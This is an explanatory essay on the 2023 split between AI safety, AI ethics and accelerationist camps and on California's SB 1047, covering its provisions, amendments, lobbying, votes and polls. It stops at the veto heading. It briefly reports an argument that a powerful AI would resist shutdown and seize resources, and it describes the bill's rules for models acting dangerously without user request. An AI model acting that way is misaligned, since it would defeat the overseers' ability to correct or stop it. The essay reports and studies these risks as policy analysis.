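On November 17, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days under a mostly new board. Many news reports explained the affair as a clash between effective altruists who feared AI and accelerationists who wanted to build it. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream around then. The article describes both philosophies as a thin cover for the industry's ordinary impulses.

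The two-sided story had some basis, since two of the directors who lost their seats had ties to effective altruism. But the board did not mention safety in its announcement, and Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of those five days, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Altman also fit the accelerationist label poorly, since in May he had signed the extinction statement and asked senators to create an agency to license powerful models.

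Reporters could readily use the camps to explain a dispute about trust between a board and its chief executive. That explanation also helped opponents of AI rules, who could now claim that safety advocates had nearly wrecked a leading company.

### Who agrees with whom

The labels of 2023 covered at least four positions, and their holders describe them differently from their opponents.

Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, argues for AI safety in steps. People can in principle build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to seize control, and may do so within years. Unless the builders take great care, such a machine will pursue goals that clash with human ones, and almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. If all of this is right, extinction is possible, and nobody yet has a convincing plan to prevent it.

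People in AI ethics start by asking who is being harmed now and who is responsible. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." On this view, talk of machines with minds of their own is a mistake about responsibility as well as technology, because it moves attention from the company to the product.

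Accelerationists argue that delay does harm too. If a medicine arrives two years late, they say, people die waiting for it, and those deaths are left out of accounts of AI's harms. They also trust markets more than regulators to find a technology's best use.

The fourth position is a forecast that AI will fall short of the hype, and people who hold it draw opposite conclusions about policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting that language models can reason reliably, signed the pause letter. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought that such models would not lead to human-level intelligence, but he worried that regulators would hold the field back. Progress since 2023 has gone against the forecast, but this does not refute the complaint about harms already happening, because that complaint never depended on the forecast.

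These people fall into different groups if they are sorted by whether they think AI will soon be powerful enough to transform civilization and whether they think governments should impose new rules on it now.

| Views in 2023 | Wanted new rules now | Opposed most new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expected transformative AI soon | Bengio, Tegmark | Andreessen, Verdon |
| Doubted it | Gebru, Bender | LeCun |

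Bengio is closer to Andreessen than to Gebru on timing, but he sides with Gebru against Andreessen on regulation. Everyone outside the table's top left cell disagrees with him about whether AI could cause human extinction. That division appeared in June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series, where LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, argued against Bengio and Tegmark. Melanie Mitchell is not related to Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*.

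Häggström favors an alliance of safety and ethics against accelerationism. He reports that Émile Torres, a philosopher who works with Gebru, instead groups safety with accelerationism. Torres argues that both grew out of the same futurist movements, and that safety researchers will join the race as soon as they think they can control the machines. Häggström at first found this absurd, but then conceded that it had some support, since the heads of the leading labs had signed the extinction statement and were still racing ahead.

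The question about rules matters most for legislation, and the ethics and safety communities were on the same side of it. A bill's sponsor can win support from people who disagree about what AI will be like in 2040.

### How deep the ethics and safety dispute goes

The stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues reject go beyond which risks each community worries about. Safety people supposedly see a technical problem, believe the hype and belong to effective altruism, while ethics people supposedly see a social problem, reject the hype and blame the builders. Neither description fits everyone in its community, and many people hold views from both.

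The labels do some damage. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it excludes a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition. "Near-term" can make people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will probably last a long time. "Long-term" is an odd word for something many people at the labs expect within a decade.

The two communities make sharply different forecasts and also tend to differ on whose interests to put first. Safety researchers lean toward protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers lean toward prioritizing those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two groups also trained in different disciplines and seldom meet. But both want companies to assess a system's impact before releasing it, and both worry that design flaws will become harder to fix as AI spreads.

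Bristow and colleagues recommend testing disputed claims together and speaking up when the other group is right. They also separate the general aim of making AI safe from particular philosophies of safety, so that a person can reject longtermism and still support a safety rule. Stix and Maas had offered lawmakers a similar idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement," a constitutional law term for agreeing on what to do while disagreeing about why.

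Still, there is a good case that the division is real. People in AI ethics say that safety groups have more money, better organization and more access to officials, and Bristow and colleagues cite Politico's 2023 reporting on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. In a coalition letter published by Free Press, rights advocates write that officials who consult them about technology leave them at the margins and treat their concerns as negligible, because they talk about present dangers "and not science fiction."

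Whether attention to one set of AI risks takes attention from the other depends on whether total attention grows. Suppose that ethics issues have 80% of public attention to AI's dangers, and that a wave of interest in extinction cuts their share to 50%. If total attention is fixed, ethics issues lose more than a third of their attention. If the total grows by more than 60%, they gain attention, because 50% of the new total is then more than 80% of the old one.

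Häggström describes two early attempts to test whether public concern about AI safety crowds out concern about AI ethics. Erich Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the letters of spring 2023 and found a substantial rise over the rest of that year. ChatGPT had just made all AI subjects more popular, though, so the letters may not have caused the rise. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems. Both results count against the crowding-out claim.

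The public can care about several AI problems at once, but a committee has a fixed number of hearings and a sponsor can carry only so many bills. A rule for models above a computing threshold would not prevent the kind of facial recognition error that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, and a ban on discriminatory hiring software would place no duty on a lab training a dangerous model. Advocates who support both measures still have to choose which to push, and donors have to choose whom to fund.

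The disagreement about whether to discuss extinction at all is harder to settle, because some ethics researchers think that discussing it helps companies and harms the public, and safety researchers cannot stop discussing it without giving up their cause. Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. His own sympathies may have affected what he noticed, and Bristow and colleagues record that some safety advocates had dismissed ethics concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues."

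### What came of it in Washington

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, seven months after the pause letter. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results, as safety researchers wanted. It also directed federal agencies to act on discrimination by algorithms and on AI's effects on workers, which mattered more to ethics researchers.

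The letters probably made the subject more urgent, but the White House was already working on it, having published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Biden's executive order put both communities' concerns into one text while the two were feuding. But a president can cancel a predecessor's order, and Donald Trump rescinded this one on his first day back in office in January 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a "total reversal" in the federal position, along with an aggressive campaign to portray AI regulation as a needless obstacle to innovation.

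Something more durable would have to come from Congress. In the fall of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums and invited company heads, researchers, labor leaders and civil rights groups. Andreessen was due to attend the one on October 24, about a week after his manifesto. The forums produced no statute. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) describes the final document as a summary with few concrete recommendations beyond more spending on AI, which the industry welcomes. By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, and most had stalled.

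Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, both of Georgetown University, thought the feud was partly to blame. Toner had been among the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. The two groups, which Arnold and Toner called doomers and ethicists, agreed with each other and with the public that AI was dangerous and needed rules, but their attacks on each other were helping to "clear the field for tech lobbyists." Andreessen's list of enemies supported the point, since he had no interest in which group won.

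They proposed measures that each group could support for its own reasons. The government would hire more people who understand AI and fund better ways to measure what models can do. Independent auditors would check companies' systems, perhaps under a public body like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Developers would report incidents and disclose their test results, and the law would make clear who is liable when AI causes harm. The pause letter had included several of these measures, and the reply to it had also called for disclosure and accountability.

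It is unclear how much the feud hurt efforts to regulate AI. Arnold and Toner themselves wrote that regulating AI over the industry's objections was always going to be difficult. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, a fight in which doomers played no part, so the camps might have lost even if they had united. California's legislature, which had a secure majority and a record of regulating technology, was a better test. It was about to vote on SB 1047 when Arnold and Toner's essay appeared in late August 2024.

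## California's SB 1047: what the bill said and how it changed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times before both chambers approved the final text in late August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

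Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it and worked with its author. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which quoted the center's extinction statement in arguing for the bill. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. A Senate committee analysis from April, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), lists about 40 supporters. Most were AI safety organizations and small technology firms, but they also included an ironworkers' council. The nine registered opponents were all business associations, and neither list includes a civil rights group.

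The bill's backers therefore came largely from one camp, but the bill dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and crimes committed by AI systems acting with little human oversight, and never mentioned extinction.

### Which models and harms the final bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models," which were models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning an existing covered model, or adjusting it with additional data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the two computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

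The bill covered developers who spent less than $100 million on training only if they started from someone else's covered model. In June, an analysis for the California State Assembly described the covered models as "not yet known to exist."

The bill's duties all concerned "critical harm," which covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
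- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties." It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not be responsible for harm from a model that repeated textbook information.

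### What a large developer would have owed

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, spending $150 million on computing. Before training begins, it has to protect the model against theft, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy it controls. It also has to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it will test for critical risks, what safeguards it will use and when it would shut the model down. The company must publish a redacted copy, send it to the state attorney general and put senior staff in charge of following the protocol.

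After training a model, the company must assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond testing. The company must also keep records of its tests that are detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It may not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains. The company makes that judgment itself, because the bill does not require a license or advance approval from the state.

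Within 30 days of releasing the model, and every year afterwards, the company must send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or a more senior executive. From 2026 it must also hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the report. If someone steals the model, or the model does something dangerous that no user requested, the company must tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. Employees can report violations or unreasonable risks to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, and the company may not punish them for it. The company must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

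If a violation causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or creates an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general can seek damages and a fine of up to 10% of the model's computing cost. For this company, the maximum fine is $15 million, rising to $45 million for later violations. If a violation has done no harm and threatens none, the attorney general can ask a court to order the company to comply but cannot seek a fine. In judging whether the company took reasonable care, the court considers how good its protocol was, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

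The bill also required firms that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work.

### What a start-up would have owed

Now suppose the company releases its model openly, so anyone can download and modify it, and a start-up spends $500,000 fine-tuning it to draft legal documents. At the price the company paid for computing, that buys 5 × 10^23 operations, one sixtieth of the fine-tuning threshold. The start-up does not have to write a protocol, hire an auditor, sign a statement or report incidents. Its cloud provider does not have to check its identity, because the job is far too small to train a covered model. To become a covered developer, the start-up would have to spend about $30 million on fine-tuning at the same price.

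The bill could still have affected the start-up indirectly. The company that built the original model would have had to account for other people's modifications in its tests and take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause critical harm. That responsibility might have led the company not to release its next model openly, so a start-up that depended on such releases had reason to worry.

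The bill left unclear how far this responsibility went. Under the final definition, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, the start-up's version was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless the start-up combined it with other software. This looks like a drafting mistake, since it would have left most fine-tuned copies outside the duties on derivatives.

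### How the provisions changed

Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was much tougher in some respects and looser in others. The middle column below follows an Assembly committee's mid-2024 summary of the bill.

| Provision | February 2024 | Mid-2024 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance on standard tests | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as mid-2024 |
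| Fine-tuned models | Always the original developer's responsibility | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, if fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
| State agency | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves another agency's rules |
| Perjury | Applies to a developer's finding that its model is safe | Applies to all compliance certificates | None |
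| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the protocol prevents harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such condition |
| Deleting a model | A court could order it | A court could order it | Not mentioned |
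| Copies to shut down | All copies and derivatives in a person's possession or control | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only those the developer controls |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026, with published reports |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Required | Removed |

The February version let a developer avoid most of the bill's other duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training, meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a dangerous capability. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) renamed this a "limited duty exemption," and legislators had removed it by mid-2024.

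### Who asked for the changes

Some early objections concerned the definition of a covered model. The February text covered models trained above the computing threshold and any model expected to perform about as well as one trained above that threshold in 2024. As training became cheaper, this clause would eventually have covered small companies. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the "vast majority of AI startups" would have no new duties. That was true in 2024, but the clause gave start-ups good reason to doubt it would stay true. The committee's analysis records that Wiener agreed to strike the words "in 2024," and legislators later replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost threshold.

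A coalition of business associations complained to the same committee that the definition "scopes in any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users." The definition did cover such fine-tuning, although most of the duties exempted derivative models. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to that exemption, arguing that lighter treatment for models built on existing ones would entrench the largest developers and discourage newcomers from training their own. Setting a limit beyond which a fine-tuned model counted as new partly answered both complaints.

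Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, made the most detailed requests. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. It accepted that developers should write and publish safety protocols, but its main objection was to letting the state judge those protocols and penalize developers before anything had gone wrong. It argued that AI safety was so new that it needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement." Anthropic wanted the state to act only against missing or dishonest protocols and imminent catastrophic risks. Under its proposal, a poor protocol would make a developer more likely to be liable if a catastrophe happened.

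Legislators granted much of this in August. Anthropic had asked them to "eliminate the Frontier Model Division," warning that an agency with a vague mandate might harm start-ups or independent developers, "depending on its opinions or political agenda." They removed the division from the bill and moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency. They also removed the perjury provisions, made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care, and added the $10 million test for fine-tuning. Anthropic called deleting a model "an extreme remedy" and proposed that courts order developers to lock it away securely. The final text did not mention deletion or adopt Anthropic's alternative.

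At Anthropic's request, legislators also dropped the rule on uniform prices, which Anthropic considered "unrelated to the primary goal of preventing catastrophic risks." The rule would have applied to Anthropic if the company sold access to a covered model. Economic Security California Action had wanted it because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to much of the computing power and many of the large models that start-ups needed. Dropping the rule simplified the bill but removed a provision that mattered to people more worried about corporate power than about catastrophe.

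Legislators refused several of Anthropic's other requests. They kept the identity checks for large computing customers, which Anthropic thought duplicated federal rules, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which it wanted to extend to 15 days. They also kept broad whistleblower protections that covered contractors, and the open-ended category of "other grave harms."

It is hard to know how much of the August revision was due to Anthropic, since other companies had made overlapping complaints. Andreessen Horowitz's August 2 letter to Wiener was less specific, at least in its opening, which raised objections too general to be much use in drafting amendments. It called the aim of protecting Californians laudable but predicted that the bill would deter investment, weaken American leadership and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

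### The votes

On May 16, all five Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee voted for the bill and neither Republican voted, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The full Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21 in the first floor vote, with seven members not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Republicans held eight of the 40 seats, so at least seven of them either voted for the bill or did not vote. The first committee vote against the bill came on July 2, from one member of the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill 11–3 on August 15.

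On August 28 the Assembly passed the bill 48–16, with 15 members not voting. Fortune (2024) reported a 41–9 vote that day, but the totals changed because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call. Forty-six Democrats and two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill. Sixteen Democrats, about a quarter of the party's members in the chamber, voted no or did not vote.

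The Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave the count as 29–9 and called the vote bipartisan. Republicans held nine seats by then, so if any of them voted yes, at least one Democrat voted no.

Between May and August, the bill lost only two yes votes in the Senate, but no votes rose from one to nine and the number of senators not voting fell from seven to one, even though the August text was easier on developers on most points. The amendments therefore did not win over the senators who had not voted in May. They may have mattered more in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which had put the bill on its suspense file, a list of bills with significant costs, many of which go no further. Wicks, who had received Anthropic's requests, voted for the bill on the floor.

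### What supporters got for the concessions

The objections narrowed the bill. Developers no longer faced a dedicated regulator, criminal liability for false certificates, or fines for violations that had hurt nobody. The bill also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. Critics could read the earlier phrase as closer to a guarantee, even though the mid-2024 text stated that it did not mean certainty. One supporter told CalMatters (2024) that removing the Frontier Model Division had weakened the bill, but still wanted it to pass.

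The main duties survived, however. Developers still had to write a protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The final bill was also stricter than the mid-2024 version in some ways. It required published protocols and earlier audits, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Most of the changes answered specific legal objections from companies and trade groups with a stake in the bill, so they are better evidence of lobbying and faulty drafting than of binary framing.

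Anthropic was the one major critic to change its position noticeably. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain of this and did not ask him to sign. It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions too freely and that the agency and the auditors might interpret their powers broadly. The business associations and Andreessen Horowitz continued to oppose the bill.

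Anthropic blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, writing that they had "underrated" the cost of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process." That may explain why some developers turned against the bill, but not why business associations opposed it. In April the associations had objected that any detailed state law would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules and that the federal government was already working on standards. Wiener could not have met those objections by amending a state bill.

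Even Anthropic became less supportive of SB 1047. Its August 2024 letter described the required protocols as flexible policies whose details were up to the companies. A year later, when it endorsed Wiener's next bill, it contrasted that bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts."

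## The campaign over SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 1047 had passed every committee and floor vote, mostly by wide margins, so by late August its opponents' best hope was a veto from Governor Newsom. He had until September 30 to decide, and both sides spent the month trying to persuade him.

### Who supported and opposed the bill

Many of the bill's best-known supporters belonged to the safety camp. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Musk, who had signed the pause letter, endorsed the bill in late August even though he had called Wiener an "utter scumbag" (White and Korte, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, Politico, 2024). By the sponsors' count, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it.

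Other supporters, including the California branch of the Service Employees International Union and the film and television actors' union SAG-AFTRA, had different reasons. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), a SAG-AFTRA spokesperson said the dangers of AI "are already being experienced," much as people in AI ethics would say. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill, noticed that some of the actors who backed it did not believe in catastrophic risk at all, and thought they simply disliked AI. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and quotes Ball on the blog Astral Codex Ten, was surprised by how fairly socialist magazines treated it.

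The opponents were just as mixed. Andreessen Horowitz led the public campaign, and OpenAI, Meta and Google also opposed the bill. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement the year before, so a leader's stated concern about extinction did not predict the company's position. Musk's company xAI supported the bill, although it would have had the same duties if it trained a covered model. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, spoke against the bill, as did Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor.

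Senior Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House science committee, organized a letter asking Newsom for a veto. Seven other California Democrats signed it: Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa (Roll Call, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill the next day. Garrison Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat.

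Neither coalition matched a camp. A union worried about its members' jobs supported the bill alongside researchers worried about human extinction, and Democrats from Silicon Valley opposed it alongside an investor whose manifesto had listed tech ethics among its enemies. Financial interest explains the opposition somewhat better than ideology does, since most of the companies and investors had a stake in avoiding new liability, but it does not explain well why Musk and employees of AI companies supported the bill.

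### Anthropic's position

In July Anthropic opposed the bill as it stood, and in August it judged that the revised version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill's supporters treated the company first as an enemy and then as a friend. An early August press release, *Poll*, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stronger AI rules, gave Anthropic as its example of the "major tech companies" lobbying against the bill. Alexander later listed Anthropic among the supporters, while Lovely wrote that it had stopped just short of endorsing the bill.

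Anthropic agreed with the safety camp about the danger, telling Newsom that serious misuse of AI might be one to three years away, but it agreed with the industry that the state should not yet dictate how to prevent it. It thought fast progress made rules urgent but also left nobody sure what good rules were, and that this "genuinely difficult dilemma" was one reason experts disagreed. This explains the disagreement without sorting people into camps, because one person can feel both pressures.

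In July Anthropic had predicted that a narrower bill would win more support. It blamed most of the opposition on provisions outside the bill's "safety core" of published protocols and liability. It argued that if the state punished companies only after a catastrophe, "honest skeptics" could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in and bear the consequences if they were wrong.

Legislators adopted enough of Anthropic's advice to partly test its prediction, and few opponents changed their position. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener and the Assembly for the August changes but told the Assembly's speaker that the bill's "underlying construct" still had substantial problems. The amended bill still let the attorney general seek a court order before any harm occurred, so Anthropic's prediction may have been right about a bill that followed all its advice.

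### Three claims against the bill

The start-up investor Y Combinator said developers could go to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener called this "categorically false," according to *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a Transformer newsletter article supporting the bill. Until mid-August the bill did carry a criminal penalty, because developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a willfully false statement, so executives risked prosecution for lying about their company's safety tests, not for honestly failing to foresee a misuse.

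Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the argument. The firm said executives would have to describe under oath the harms that a new model might cause, which is partly guesswork. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, and the state would learn very little from the certificates. Legislators removed the perjury provisions in August, which addressed both versions.

The same firm told Wiener that the bill would cover start-ups because early-stage companies "routinely" spend more than $100 million on training, and it cited the sums investors had put into them. But the bill counted only the computing cost of training one model, and start-ups also spend investors' money on staff, data and experiments.

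The firm also counted at least three existing models above the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Google and Meta had trained these two models from scratch, so the threshold for them was 10^26 operations, which neither reached.

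The firm's argument about the future was partly right. It compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that restricted the sale of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. A computing threshold alone does become outdated in this way, but the bill also had a cost threshold, which would exclude more training runs as computing got cheaper. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million and the bill no longer covers it. Fine-tuning had no cost threshold when the firm wrote its letter on August 2, so cheaper computing could eventually have brought smaller companies under the bill. Legislators added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning two weeks later.

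Li made the best-known claim about open models when she wrote in Fortune that the bill's shutdown requirement, which opponents called a "kill switch," would devastate the open-source community. The final text applied this requirement only to copies the developer controlled, so people who had downloaded a model could have kept using it. The February version was broader, and *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) suggests that that version's unfamiliar language about open models helped make the bill a target for criticism.

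Lofgren and her colleagues made a stronger objection, telling Newsom that it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products." The bill required only reasonable care, but a company cannot take back or repair a model it has published. The duty to guard against other people's modifications might therefore still have discouraged open releases, though nobody could show in 2024 whether it would.

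The weaker claim had influential backers. Lofgren's group cited Li's article in its letter, and Pelosi described Li as California's leading AI academic. Neither the article nor the politicians mentioned Li's AI company, which Andreessen Horowitz had funded, according to a passage Alexander quotes. Li later replied that rules for AI should involve the people building it, and that large companies had long had the most say.

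### Two claims for the bill

Supporters said the bill would only write into law what the companies had already promised. This was true of its main duty, since 16 companies, including Anthropic, had committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Those commitments did not include the bill's fines, yearly outside audits with published reports, or 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Companies could also change a voluntary policy whenever they liked. Wiener wanted a law for this reason, which is probably also part of why the companies opposed one.

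Bengio and colleagues also correctly stressed that the bill would not require companies to get a license or other permission from a government agency to train a model. Their description of the bill as a bare minimum was less convincing. When they wrote on August 7, the text still included a new state regulator and allowed fines before any harm had occurred. Legislators removed both provisions within weeks, and supporters still thought the bill worth passing.

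The opponents' claims were generally less accurate about the bill's text than the supporters'. Most of the opponents' claims began as reasonable complaints about an earlier draft, but some people kept repeating them after legislators had fixed the problems.

### What each side called the other

Each side accused the other of spreading fear. In Kohler and Klaus's summary, opponents said the bill rested on "alarmist fantasies." Wiener called Andreessen Horowitz fearmongers in a July 1 letter, and the firm objected to the word in its reply. Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that the bill dealt with things people were already trying to do, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that this was "not science fiction at all."

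Supporters also used a binary, setting the public against rich technology companies. Transformer wrote that Newsom stood with "the billionaires, not the people." Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice described a "moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street" in a Guardian opinion article. Alexander quotes a passage from the socialist magazine Jacobin that reduces the dispute to "capitalism versus humanity."

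That framing may have brought in allies. Alexander thought many socialists had seen safety advocates as industry stooges who exaggerated the dangers of AI to advertise it, and that the fight over SB 1047 had shown otherwise. After the veto, some safety advocates talked about allying with unions and AI ethics groups behind a much broader bill. Ball warned that this would turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause," and suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

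### The polls

Supporters and opponents each published polls showing that Californians agreed with them. In May the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The interviewers described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful systems and add safeguards against catastrophic harm, but gave no arguments against it. The proposal was supported by 77% of respondents, including 73% of Republicans.

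In August, the California Chamber of Commerce circulated a survey with a very different result, summarized in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). The pollster first told respondents that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The next question described SB 1047 as a law under which "small startup companies" might owe tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats." It added that such rules might drive companies out of the state, and gave no argument for the bill. Only 28% of respondents supported it.

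A Chamber spokesperson told Lovely that the question came directly from the bill's language. When the pollster did the interviews, the bill did include a new state agency and fines that could be imposed before any harm occurred. But a first fine could have reached $10 million only for a model that took at least $100 million of computing to train, which rules out any company most people would call a small start-up. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring."

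AIPI's own polls found 59% support in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month. AIPI (2024) included arguments from both sides in the July question, but opponents distrusted the institute's wording. So its director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new poll with Ball. Their question, in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, listed the bill's main requirements, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and then the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

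| Poll of likely California voters, 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 18–22 | 800 | For only | 77% | Not reported |
| Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | 1,005 | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 | Both | 62% | 25% |

Support was 34 points higher in the agreed poll than in the Chamber's. Chance differences between samples of this size would rarely exceed about five points. Part of the gap could come from the different survey firms, or from amendments legislators made between the polls, but most of it is surely due to differences in the questions.

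The polls therefore show that whether a majority supported the bill could depend on how the question was worded. They cannot show what Californians thought before being polled, and most had probably never heard of the bill. The agreed question was fairer than the others, but it was one of many fair ways to describe the bill, and it ended with the supporters' argument, which people may remember best because it came last.

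The same problem affects the question of who should regulate AI. Rosenblatt's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. When Colson and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress did not act, 47% said it should and 34% wanted only federal rules.

In the agreed poll, 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported the bill when asked a plain question, a gap of 15 points. Later in the poll, the pollsters named people and groups on each side, including Musk, Hinton and a union in favor, and Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor against. Given those names, 50% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans agreed more with the supporters, as did 48% of respondents overall. Party loyalty gave voters little guidance, because a well-known ally of Republicans supported the bill and a well-known Democrat opposed it. The two questions also differed in other ways, so the names may not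 account for the whole change.

These polls suggest that public opinion did not stop the bill. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), published by Economic Security Project Action, which paid for the poll, reports that 80% of 1,136 registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign. None of the polls tested whether describing the debate as doomers against accelerationists affected voters' opinions, because no pollster randomly gave some voters that description and withheld it from others.

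### The veto message

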